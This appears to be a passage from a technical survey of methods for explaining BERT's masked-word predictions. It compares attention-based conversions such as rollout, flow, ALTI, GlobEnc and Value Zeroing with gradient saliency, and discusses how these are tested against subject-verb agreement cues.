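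*The Unheard Alternative* (2025), a study of speech-to-text models, criticises explanations that ignore a difference in length between target and foil. It also corrects the probabilities to account for the fact that a string of pieces may be only the beginning of a longer word. BERT needs that correction less, since a visible next word such as "not" already shows where the verb ends. But if "admire" requires one mask and "admires" two, their scores come from different inputs. Discarding such items, as Goldberg did, is crude but ensures that the compared scores come from the same input. A probe could keep these items, because it outputs a tag and needs only one [MASK].

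### Cues to the right of the blank

In "Sara noticed [MASK] white hospitals", from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, the target is "these", the foil is "this", and the cue is "hospitals". A left-to-right model would have to predict the masked word from "Sara noticed" alone, and either word can follow that. The GPT-2 items in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* also test determiner-noun agreement, but there the model predicts the noun from the determiner. After "Craig explored that grocery", the target is "store", the foil is "stores", and the cue is "that".

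The cue-attractor rule extends easily to such sentences if the two sets include nouns from both sides of the mask. "Hospitals" agrees with "these", but "Sara" doesn't, so it counts as an attractor. The extension also changes old items, so that "Anne" becomes a second attractor in "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne". Random scores would put "pictures" above "Martha" half the time, but above both names only a third of the time. BERT's pass rates would therefore be comparable with Ding and Koehn's only if the chance level is reported with them.

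Reusing their prefixes raises another problem, because BERT's input must have something after the blank. Putting [SEP] right after [MASK] would indicate that the text ends with the hidden token, and BERT might well give a full stop a higher probability than any verb. *What BERT is not* (2019) adds a full stop and [SEP] after the blank, which works for its own items because the hidden word ends the sentence. Doing the same with the reused prefixes would produce unnatural sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do."

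*Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (2020) reports that models that use context on both sides of a word can process unfinished text without a drastic loss in performance, but that BERT is less stable, since a new word can change the labels it gave to earlier ones. *Teaching BERT to Wait* (2022) says that partial sentences differ from the complete ones in the training data and recommends fine-tuning on both. However, these studies concern labelling words rather than filling blanks, and fine-tuning BERT somewhat changes the model one set out to explain.

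Keeping the rest of the sentence avoids unnatural input, but it may reveal the answer. Goldberg dropped the Wikipedia cases with "is" and "are" for this reason. In a sentence like "The players near the coach [MASK] brothers", the noun after the verb is enough to show that the verb is plural. Results were generally a bit higher with these cases included, as one would expect if BERT uses that noun. Similarly, if a sentence from the gender sets continued "because [MASK] had lost her keys", BERT could predict "she" from "her" without working out whom the pronoun refers to.

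Such a leak doesn't make BERT's prediction wrong, and a faithful explanation should report it. But while "brothers" would enter the cue set as a plural noun, "her" is not a noun, so an explanation that correctly gave "her" the top score would get no credit. Marvin and Linzen's templates are safer. In "the game that the guard hates [MASK] bad", the adjective has the same form in singular and plural, so it doesn't reveal the verb's number. Restoring the sentence endings would also separate items that Ding and Koehn merged because they were identical up to the verb.

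A third option replaces every word after the blank with [MASK]. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) does this to estimate how much a word helps BERT predict later ones. BERT gives no joint probability for several blanks, so the study has to assume they are independent, which it describes as a strong assumption. An agreement test needs only the first blank, so it doesn't need this assumption. But the masks still reveal the sentence's length, and BERT's training rarely included so many masks at once. Kauf and Ivanova left a similar method out of their main results because BERT is known to generate poor text that way.

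None of the three options reproduces the 2021 test exactly. For template data, complete sentences with endings checked for leaks seem the best choice because they come closest to BERT's normal input. Natural text would need much more checking.

### Pieces and special tokens in the input

The tokenizer can also split an input word into pieces, each of which gets its own score. *Inseq* (2023), which presents a software toolkit for such explanations, says that merging these scores into one per word is often overlooked. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives a word the highest score among its pieces, while *More Than Words* (2021) uses the average.

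How one combines the scores of a word's pieces can decide the result of a plausibility test. Suppose a cue splits into three pieces that score 0.2 each, and an attractor is a single token that scores 0.5. The cue scores higher than the attractor if one adds the pieces (0.6), but lower if one takes their average or maximum (0.2). The maximum can also mislead when pieces have opposite signs. If a word's pieces score 0.5 and −0.4, the maximum is 0.5, even though the two nearly cancel. Adding is the natural choice for Integrated Gradients because its scores are shares of one total, which only a sum preserves.

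Attention needs two rules for combining the pieces of a split word, because the word can be at either end of a weight. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) add up the weights going to a word's pieces and average the weights coming from them, so the weights leaving each word still add up to 1. About 8% of the words in their data were split.

Special tokens are harder to handle. Over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], so it would often top a ranking that included it. Clark and colleagues ignore [SEP] and [CLS] when they check which word a head attends to most. A plausibility test can do the same, since grammar provides no standard for how important [SEP] should be. But leaving these tokens out hides how much attention they received. If [SEP] has 0.9 of the attention and "pictures" has 0.06, rescaling over the remaining tokens raises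 the weight of "pictures" to 0.6. The words keep the same ranking, but the explanation looks much more decisive than the original weights. A report of the scores should therefore state the share of attention that went to excluded tokens.

### Prompted models and fine-tuned classifiers

*Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations of a word predicted at [MASK] with explanations of a label predicted at [CLS]. The two tasks were telling positive tweets from negative ones and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the tweets, a prompted model received the text followed by "It was [MASK]." and predicted "great" for positive or "terrible" for negative, while a fine-tuned classifier received only the tweet. The models were two sizes of BERT and the larger RoBERTa, and the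 training sets ranged from eight examples to all available data.

Zhou and colleagues scored words using attention from the last layer, Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling, which estimates a word's average contribution across different combinations of words. They scored only the words of the task input, not the prompt. To test plausibility, they measured how highly the scores ranked the words that human annotators had marked. To test faithfulness, they masked words in order of importance and recorded how fast performance fell.

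With little training data, explanations of prompted models were significantly more plausible than those of fine-tuned classifiers on both tasks. With more data, explanations of the fine-tuned classifiers were more plausible, but the difference at the largest sizes was not significant. Faithfulness depended more on the method. Attention in prompted models gave the least faithful explanations at every training size, while Shapley value sampling on fine-tuned classifiers gave more faithful explanations than any method did on prompted models. Shapley value sampling also gave the most plausible explanations on average across all settings. For RoBERTa with eight examples, however, attention was equally plausible on tweets (0.56) and more plausible on sentence pairs (0.53 compared with 0.50).

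The two kinds of models also differ in their input and in how well they learn from a few examples, so [MASK] is not necessarily a better place to explain than [CLS]. A classifier that has barely learned the task may rely on odd words, and a faithful explanation of it should then look implausible. Zhou and colleagues suggest that prompted models learn the task faster.

The label words are a further complication. One of the three prompting methods searched for its prompt automatically, and its label words were "ragged" for negative and "soldiers" for positive. It is strange to ask what raised the score of "soldiers" for a cheerful tweet, even if the model classifies the tweet correctly.

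### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes stating five things with every set of importance scores. Their initials spell SCOPE. For the running example, a contract could look like this:

| Part | Choice for "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne" |
|---|---|
| Score | $S_{\text{do}}-S_{\text{does}}$ |
| Conditioning (what stays fixed) | [CLS], [SEP], [MASK] and the full stop |
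| Output | "do" rather than "does" at the blank |
| Process | one pass, with one hidden word |
| Eligible features | the seven visible words |

A fixed token keeps its actual value in the input but can't receive importance. For Integrated Gradients, the baseline then contains the token's real embedding, so the embedding at that position stays constant along the path. This also changes the scores of the other words. Gradient times input uses the slope at a single point, so fixing a token only removes its score from the list.

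The example also allows a narrower setup in which "not disgust Anne" stays fixed and only the words before the blank are eligible. BERT would receive a natural sentence, and the candidates would be the same as in Ding and Koehn's test. This doesn't prevent leakage. If "brothers" stays in the input and already determines the verb, the earlier words can only share whatever influence is left.

Nguyen measured how much such choices matter, using Integrated Gradients on a left-to-right model that answered 120 short questions. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the importance and the question 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens, especially the one that opens the text. Someone who wants to know which part of the question mattered could easily misread these scores, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed, the new ranking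 of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its raw score changed the ranking even more (a correlation of 0.57). These results show that "the importance of a word" can be too vague to test, though they come from one method and mainly one model, and BERT may be more or less sensitive.

To follow the contract, a faithfulness test should also change only the eligible words and measure the effect on the same score that the explanation is about. A comparison in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* is uneven by this standard. Its gradient methods explain the target alone, but its faithfulness test measures how blanking out words changes the target's probability relative to the foil. A gradient method could therefore score worse even if it explains the target correctly. The contract doesn't specify whether to explain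 the target alone or relative to the foil, and for Nguyen that depends on the purpose of the explanation.

### Many blanks over many steps

Masked-diffusion models generate text by starting from a row of blanks and filling them over many steps. Suppose that such a model has to complete "The [MASK] of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne". If it fills in "pictures" first, then "pictures" is a cue for "do". If it fills in "do" first, then "do" is the cue and "pictures" the word to explain. The division into cue and target depends on the order of filling, which can differ from one run to the next. (BERT would predict both blanks at once and might produce "picture" and "do".)

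Nguyen distinguishes three questions about these models, using the prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris" as an example. The first is what explains the partly filled text at some step, given the prompt and the earlier steps. The second is which step was most responsible for "Paris" rather than another capital. The third is which words of the prompt explain the final answer. An answer to the second question assigns importance to steps instead of words, so masking words can't test it. One would have to change or skip a step and let the model finish.

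Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, turned this into a method. At step $t$, it explains the score

$$F_t=\sum_i m_i\log p_t(y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the target token at position $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if the position counts at this step and 0 if not. (Where the number of filled positions grows, an adjusted average replaces the sum.) The method then applies Integrated Gradients inside a chosen layer, moving from the layer's state with the prompt masked to its state with the prompt visible. The tokens generated so far stay fixed. With the 24 layers and 64 steps of their model, one generated text could have 1,536 lists of scores.

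The target can be the text the model has produced so far, which reflects the model's actual behaviour but changes from step to step. It can also be a fixed text that someone supplies, so that scores can be compared across steps. Subtracting the scores for two fixed texts gives a version of target minus foil.

In one experiment, the model filled in the third sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. Words on both sides of the gap were important, especially those next to it, and words on the left were more important than words on the right. Relying more on the context was associated with better sentences only in the later steps, so averaging over all steps would have hidden the connection. The sentences were poor, with a word-overlap score of about 12 out of 100. The model was adapted from GPT-2, which may be one reason the words on the left were more important.

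Another experiment used puzzles in which a chain of facts leads to one of two answers. The difference between the scores for the right and wrong answers was concentrated on the correct chain of facts, about as strongly when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. A plausibility test that only checked whether the important words were the relevant ones would therefore pass the explanations in both cases. Ding and Koehn's rule reverses when the prediction is wrong, so it would at least treat the two cases differently, but applying it to a diffusion model requires first choosing a step.

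## From attention matrices to one score per word

Once a tester has chosen an output, such as $S_{\text{do}}-S_{\text{does}}$, a gradient method gives each token a score for that output. Attention requires more decisions. For "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the smaller BERT produces 144 attention matrices of size 11 × 11, or 17,424 weights. To apply the plausibility rule, the tester must reduce these to one number each for "pictures", "Martha" and "Anne".

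### Choosing a row and a head

BERT predicts the verb from the vector at [MASK], so the obvious weights to use are those leaving that position. If $m$ is the position of [MASK], head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives token $j$ the score

$$\psi_j=\alpha^{\ell,h}_{m,j}.$$

This ignores the other 143 heads. Averaging over the $H$ heads of a layer uses more of them:

$$\psi_j=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{m,j}.$$

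One can then average over layers too. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, also consider the highest weight any head gives a token. The average and the maximum can rank tokens differently. Suppose one head gives "pictures" 0.6 and "Martha" 0.3, and another gives "pictures" 0 and "Martha" 0.4. "Martha" has the higher average (0.35 against 0.3), but "pictures" has the higher maximum (0.6 against 0.4).

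A row from one layer also gives little information about the other layers. By layer 12, the vector at "Martha" has passed through 11 layers and may carry information from "pictures", so a large weight on that position may not mean that the word "Martha" matters. In layer 1, each vector still represents a single token, but the layer 1 weights can't show what later layers do.

Some heads seem to specialise in grammar. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a rule that links a word to whichever other word it attends to most, and compared the links with grammatical annotation of newspaper text. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. The best head for subjects improved less on that baseline, with 58.5% against 45.5%. Its attention also runs in the wrong direction for an agreement test, from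 the subject to the verb, while a score for the blank requires attention from the verb's position to the subject.

These figures are for the best of 144 heads for each relation. A tester who picks the best head on the test sentences will overestimate its accuracy. If 144 independent heads ranked a cue and an attractor at random in 100 sentences, the best would get about 63 right on average. The bias should be smaller for BERT, because heads in the same layer often behave alike, but it won't disappear. The tester can avoid it by choosing the head on other sentences, preferably with different templates and nouns, and then keeping it fixed.

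### Why so much attention goes to [SEP]

[SEP] gets over half of the attention in BERT's middle layers. The texts that Clark and colleagues used had up to 128 tokens, including two [SEP] tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given [SEP] only about 1/64 of the total.

Clark and colleagues think attending to [SEP] is probably a "no-op", something a head does when its usual function doesn't apply. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. The gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to the attention weights on [SEP] is also very small from layer 5 onwards, so small changes to these weights would hardly affect the predictions. They think it less likely that [SEP] gathers information about the whole segment for other positions to read, because in the heads concerned, the [SEP] positions give more than 90% of their attention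 to [SEP] tokens and so gather little from the words.

The value vectors help to explain how a weight can be large and matter so little. After a head has weighted them, a further linear map $W_O$ carries the result into the layer's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, combine the map that produces the values and $W_O$ into one function, $f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)W_O$, and use the length of the weighted vector as the score:

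$$\psi_j=\lVert \alpha_{m,j}\,f(x_j)\rVert.$$

For [SEP], the attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. If [MASK] gives a cue a weight of 0.1, an attractor 0.2 and [SEP] 0.6, and their vectors have lengths 1, 1 and 0.1, multiplying weight by length gives scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.06. [SEP] drops from first to last, but the attractor still scores higher than the cue.

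Scoring a whole layer involves adding the weighted vectors from all heads and then measuring the length of the sum. Contributions that point in opposite directions cancel in this sum, which an average of the attention weights can't reflect.

The pattern does not hold for every kind of input. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found that [CLS] and [SEP] received very little attention when BERT processed program code. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against drawing conclusions from attention between words alone if attention to special tokens matters to the model. A tester can still reasonably leave [SEP] out of a plausibility ranking, but should measure its vectors before calling the omission harmless.

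### Rollout and flow

Norm-based scores correct the weights within a layer but do not trace them back to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do that. Both start by averaging the heads of each layer into one matrix $W^{\ell}$. They then allow for the residual connection, the step in which a layer adds a position's old vector back in:

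$$A^{\ell}=0.5\,W^{\ell}+0.5\,I.$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the old vector, which stays at its own position. Attention rollout multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers and reads off the row for [MASK]:

$$R=A^{L}A^{L-1}\cdots A^{1},\qquad \psi_j=R_{m,j}.$$

In a toy example, a model has two layers and four input tokens, in the order cue, attractor, [MASK], [SEP]. The attention weights from [MASK] to these tokens are (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) in layer 1 and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6) in layer 2, and the other tokens attend only to themselves. Of the two words, the cue gets more of [MASK]'s attention in layer 1 and the attractor gets more in layer 2.

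With the residual connection included, the [MASK] row becomes (0.25, 0.05, 0.55, 0.15) in layer 1 and (0.05, 0.1, 0.55, 0.3) in layer 2. The cue can reach the final [MASK] vector by two routes. The first stays at the cue's position in layer 1 and moves to [MASK] in layer 2, contributing 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. The second moves to [MASK] in layer 1 and stays there, contributing 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. The cue's total is 0.1875. The attractor's total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.1275, so rollout ranks the cue above the attractor.

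Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow between the final [MASK] vector and each input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so attention flow uses the smallest weight along a route where rollout multiplies the weights. The cue gets 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 and the attractor 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Each token's score is calculated separately, so the scores need not add up to 1.

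| Method | Cue | Attractor | [MASK] | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 alone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two layers | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Rollout, no residual connection | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Rollout, equal residual weight | 0.1875 | 0.1275 | 0.3025 | 0.3825 |
| Rollout, 0.2 attention and 0.8 residual | 0.102 | 0.0564 | 0.6724 | 0.1692 |
| Flow, equal residual weight | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

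Without the residual connection, the attractor would come first again. The ranking therefore depends on the weight given to that connection, which Abnar and Zuidema set to one half without measuring it. Rollout and flow also leave out the value vectors, layer normalization (which rescales each vector) and the feed-forward networks.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on BERT with masked pronouns. In "The author talked to Sara about [MASK] book", they compared the scores of "author" and "Sara" with BERT's preference for "his" or "her". Both methods matched BERT's preference, while raw attention varied a lot between layers. In "Mary convinced John of [MASK] love", only flow matched it. Two sentences are not much evidence, and Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution because the methods make many simplifying assumptions. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*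 (2020) adds that they compared the two methods only with raw attention, not with other ways of assigning relevance.

### Measuring the residual connection

How much of a vector comes from attention and how much from the residual connection? Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, answered this by extending the norm-based score. Apart from a constant, they write the output of the attention block at position $i$ as an exact sum of vectors, one for each input token $j$:

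$$F_i(x_j)=g\Big(\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{i,j}f^{h}(x_j)+\mathbf{1}[i=j]\,x_i\Big).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[i=j]\,x_i$ adds the token's old vector to its contribution to itself, and $g$ applies the contribution's part of the layer normalization. The score is the length $\lVert F_i(x_j)\rVert$.

By this measure, only 18.8% of the average vector in the smaller BERT came from other positions. Attention weights alone would give 97.1%, and rollout's equal split would give 48.6%. The share was higher for [MASK], at 19% to 30% in the middle and later layers, as expected, since the model has to fill that position from context. In the two-layer example, the cue still ranks first when attention is given a weight of 0.2, but its lead over the attractor shrinks from 0.06 to about 0.046. If the example had different attention weights, the same change could reverse the order.

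Context can matter a lot overall even when its share in each layer is small. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that the residual connection in a later layer carries a vector that already contains context from earlier layers. The 2021 score also leaves out the effect of the feed-forward network.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) also includes a BERT layer's second residual connection and normalization, which come after the feed-forward network. It applies both to the vectors $F_i(x_j)$, measures the lengths of the results, and combines the layers by rollout. It still leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network, whose non-linear function doesn't split into one part per token.

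Modarressi and colleagues checked each ingredient by comparing the resulting scores with gradient times input. They fine-tuned BERT as a classifier and used the [CLS] row. The table gives average rank correlations for film reviews (SST-2) and sentence pairs (MNLI), with rollout in every case:

| Scores combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Attention weights, equal residual weight | −0.24 | −0.05 |
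| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Norms and measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| The same with the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| GlobEnc (both normalizations) | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Including more of the layer doesn't steadily improve the scores. Adding only the first normalization eliminates the agreement, and adding the second as well restores it. Most of the gain comes from the vector lengths and the measured residual. However, the table shows only how closely each conversion matches one gradient method, so it can't show that any conversion is better than that method.

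Length is also a crude measure of contribution because it ignores direction. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, ask instead how close each token's vector $F_i(x_j)$ lies to the block's whole output $y_i$. Their method, ALTI, uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in every dimension:

$$c_{i,j}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-F_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-F_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}.$$

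They chose this distance because a few dimensions of BERT's vectors have very large values, which would dominate a measure that squares them.

Suppose that the cue contributes (3, 1), the attractor (−1, 0) and [MASK] itself (0, 1), so that the output is (2, 2). The attractor and [MASK] have vectors of equal length, so a norm-based method gives them the same score. ALTI instead uses each vector's Manhattan distance from the output, which is 2 for the cue, 5 for the attractor and 3 for [MASK]. Subtracting these from 4, the Manhattan length of the output, leaves 2, −1 and 1. ALTI sets the negative value to zero and divides by the total, which gives the cue 2/3, [MASK] 1/3 and the attractor 0. A vector that works against the output can therefore get the same score as one that has no effect. ALTI combines the layers by rollout, as GlobEnc does, but its analysis of each layer stops before the feed-forward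 network.

### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* takes a different approach, which avoids splitting the layer into parts. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head of a layer and recomputes the layer's output at position $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ and the original $\tilde x_i$:

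$$C_{i,j}=1-\cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\,\tilde x_i\big).$$

To score "pictures" for the blank, one sets its value vectors to zero and measures how much the direction of the vector at [MASK] changes. The queries and keys are unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. Removing "pictures" from the layer's input would also change those weights, so the score would partly reflect that change.

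The comparison uses the output of the whole layer, so it includes the feed-forward network, both residual connections and both normalizations. However, the layer has to run again for every token. The key of "pictures" also helps determine how much attention is left for the other words, but Value Zeroing doesn't measure this influence because it holds that effect constant by design.

Each layer still gives a separate matrix, so getting a single score per word again requires rollout. Rollout treats the entries as shares passed from layer to layer, although a cosine distance is not really a share. Even so, Value Zeroing highlighted the cues in agreement sentences better than the other scores of this type, which the study calls context mixing scores.

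### One ranking for two answers

All of these conversions, from a single row to Value Zeroing, describe how BERT builds its vector at [MASK]. None uses the output layer, which turns that vector into a score for "do" or "does", so they are all output-independent.

Replacing the final layer with the agreement probe restricts a gradient to grammatical number, but it doesn't change any attention weight, vector length or Value Zeroing score. The probe therefore can't remove the influence of "polling station" on "vote" from an attention-based explanation.

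Suppose a tester asks for explanations of both "do" and "does" in the same sentence. The plausibility rule requires a cue to rank first for "do" and an attractor to rank first for "does". Raw attention gives the same ranking both times, so, ties aside, it passes for exactly one of the two answers.

Ding and Koehn explained only the verb form that the model predicted. When the model is accurate, this hides the fact that attention gives the same scores whichever form is being explained. Suppose that attention ranks a cue first in 90% of sentences, regardless of whether the model is right. With BERT, whose accuracy on the BLiMP agreement sentences is 0.96, attention would pass the test 86.8% of the time (0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1). With Ding and Koehn's Transformer, which was right for only 59% of the Syneval prefixes, it would pass 57.2% of the time. Attention may favour attractors more often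 when a model makes a mistake, which would raise these figures. But if the test explained both forms of every verb, any score that doesn't depend on the output would pass exactly 50% of the time, however accurate the model is.

The single ranking can still correctly identify which word decided between the two forms. If "pictures" raises the score of "do" and lowers that of "does", it belongs near the top whichever form BERT preferred. The plausibility rule has the narrower concern of which noun supports the form in question, and a score without a sign can't show whether a noun supports that form or counts against it.

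Ranking words by gradient length also gives the same ranking for both answers, because swapping target and foil reverses the gradient of $S_{\text{do}}-S_{\text{does}}$ without changing its length. The dot product of the gradient with the word's embedding avoids this problem because the swap changes its sign.

### Bringing the output into the score

Multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient makes the score depend on the output:

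$$\psi_j=\sum_h \alpha^{\ell,h}_{m,j}\,\frac{\partial S_y}{\partial \alpha^{\ell,h}_{m,j}}.$$

This is a first-order estimate of how much $S_y$ would fall if the weights on token $j$ went to zero. If $S_y$ is the model's output for the target minus its output for the foil, swapping the two reverses the sign of every token's score and therefore the ranking, so the method can pass the test both when the target is "do" and when it is "does".

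The estimate assumes that each weight can change independently, although softmax makes every row add up to 1. It also covers only one layer. In the last layer, only the [MASK] row affects the prediction, but its weights apply to vectors that already combine information from several words. In an earlier layer, "pictures" might pass information to "of", which later passes it to [MASK], and the earlier layer's [MASK] row would not show that first step.

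*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* follows such routes through all the layers. It calculates the relevance of each head's attention by layer-wise relevance propagation, combines this with gradients, and removes negative contributions along the way. The scores are specific to one output class, so they can differ between "do" and "does". But because negative contributions are removed, the scores can't show that "Martha" counts against "do".

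Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell,h}$. Applied to the [MASK] row of BERT, the score would be

$$\psi_j=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell,h}\,\alpha^{\ell,h}_{m,j}.$$

To learn the coefficients, they hide random parts of many training texts from the model and record the probability it then assigns to its original output. They adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible parts correlate as closely as possible with the logits of the recorded probabilities. This selects heads systematically and without using the test examples. With 2,000 texts and 32 random removals for each, training takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, a new explanation can be computed from the attention weights alone.

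AT2 predicted the effect of removals better than average attention or gradient norm, and about as well as methods that perform many removals for each new text. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked nearly as well as those learned from the task's data. Because AT2 is trained on removals, its success on removal tests partly reflects that training and may not carry over to other tests.

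Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked only with left-to-right models. A version for BERT would need only 144 coefficients, but a fixed set would still produce the same word scores whether the tester was explaining "do" or "does". A tester could instead train the coefficients to predict how removing words changes the plural verb's score minus the singular verb's, and reverse the signs to explain a singular verb. The explanation would then depend on whether the verb is singular or plural, but not on which verb it is.

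### The case for using saliency instead

If attention needs this much repair, one could use gradients from the start instead. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue for doing so, at least when a developer wants to find which input words mattered most for a prediction and needs a faithful answer more than a plausible one.

Saliency methods address that goal directly and usually follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output. An attention weight reflects only one point in that computation, where each vector may already contain information from other words. Researchers often judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why they shouldn't just use the gradients. They don't think convenience is a good reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and many saliency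 methods need at most one extra backward pass.

They limit the claim in several ways. They don't endorse any particular saliency method and accept that some are unreliable. They consider the role of attention inside a model a legitimate research subject, and they allow that attention may suit other users, citing a study in which people completed a task faster with the help of attention trained for that purpose. They also concede that a list of word scores explains a deep model only in a very narrow sense.

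Lopardo and colleagues support the case with a mathematical comparison. They study a classifier with a single attention layer, where the weights from [CLS] apply directly to the words and no earlier layer has mixed them. With one head, its output is

$$S=w\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t v_t,$$

where $w$ is the final layer and $v_t$ the value vector of word $t$. Let $\bar v=\sum_s\alpha_s v_s$ be the weighted average of the value vectors, $W_v$ and $W_k$ the matrices that produce values and keys, and $q$ the query of [CLS]. The gradient for the embedding $e_t$ is then

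$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_t}=\alpha_t\Big[W_v^{\top}w+\frac{w\cdot(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt d}\,W_k^{\top}q\Big].$$

Changing a word's embedding changes the value the word supplies, which gives the first term in the brackets. It also changes how much attention the word attracts, which gives the second term. Both terms are multiplied by $\alpha_t$, so gradients and attention should correlate to some extent in such a model, although only the gradient contains $w$.

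In gradient times input, the first term becomes $\alpha_t\,(w\cdot v_t)$, the word's own contribution to the output. Suppose the output is a plural score, a cue has an attention weight of 0.2 and $w\cdot v_t=2$, and an attractor has a weight of 0.5 and $w\cdot v_t=-1$. Attention ranks the attractor first, but the contributions are 0.4 and −0.5, so the cue supports the plural and the attractor opposes it. For a singular score with the opposite $w$, both signs change and the attractor ranks first. A word with $w\cdot v_t=0$ contributes nothing through this term, however large its attention weight.

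Lopardo and colleagues made the same comparison for LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with an unknown-word token and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts without repeated words, they show that LIME's score for a word is approximately

$$\frac{3}{2}\,w\cdot\big(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_t^{\text{unk}}v_t^{\text{unk}}\big),$$

where "unk" marks the values for the replacement token. LIME therefore compares what the word contributes with what its replacement would contribute. Both methods use the final layer, and both can give negative scores.

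The formulas show that attention weights leave out the sign of a word's effect, even in a model where the weights apply directly to the words. That model has no residual connections, feed-forward networks or further layers, so the formulas can't show that gradients are faithful in BERT. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that errors could build up across layers.

Later conversions weaken Bastings and Filippova's claim that only saliency can take the whole path from input to output into account. ALTI follows information through every layer except the output layer. Ferrando and colleagues report that it beat several gradient methods on removal tests for BERT and two related models, including a verb-agreement test that used BERT's [MASK] row.

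The argument about computation time is less clear. Modarressi and colleagues say that gradients have not replaced attention mainly because they take too long to compute. Their most striking comparison, two hours against five seconds for 256 sentences, involves gradients between all pairs of hidden vectors in every layer, which aren't needed to explain one verb. AT2 is stronger evidence, because after training it was more than eight times faster than a backward pass. That speedup matters for a large model with many outputs to explain, but hardly for BERT and an eleven-token sentence.

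*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that gradients are also a doubtful standard for judging attention, because gradient methods disagree considerably with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Correlation with a single gradient method is therefore weak evidence for or against attention, even when it is high, as GlobEnc's is.

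Much of the evidence against attention as an explanation comes from models unlike BERT. Bastings and Filippova note that the debate mostly concerned recurrent text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, where random weights barely affected performance. In machine translation, uniform weights made performance much worse. Lopardo and colleagues cite a review by Bibal and others, which concludes that how well attention works as an explanation depends heavily on the task, and that syntax is among the more favourable cases. Filling a blank should be favourable too, since information about "pictures" can reach [MASK] only through attention.

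## Plausibility: whether the scores fall on the expected words

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* comes closest to applying Ding and Koehn's tests to attention in BERT. It compares raw attention, most of the conversions described above, three gradient methods and random scores. One evaluation checks whether the scores fall on the cue, another compares them with a probe, and a third compares them with the effect of blanking words out.

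### Cue alignment

The five BLiMP sets in the study cover three kinds of agreement. In "Kristen [MASK] fixed this chair", the verb must agree with its subject ("has", not "have"). In "Jeffrey has not passed [MASK] museums", the determiner must agree with its noun ("these", not "this"). In "Many teenagers were helping [MASK]", the pronoun must agree with the subject ("themselves", not "herself"). A parser located the targets and cues. The study tested BERT, RoBERTa and the part of ELECTRA that learns to fill blanks, each before and after fine-tuning to choose between target and foil. It used RoBERTa and ELECTRA only in this first evaluation.

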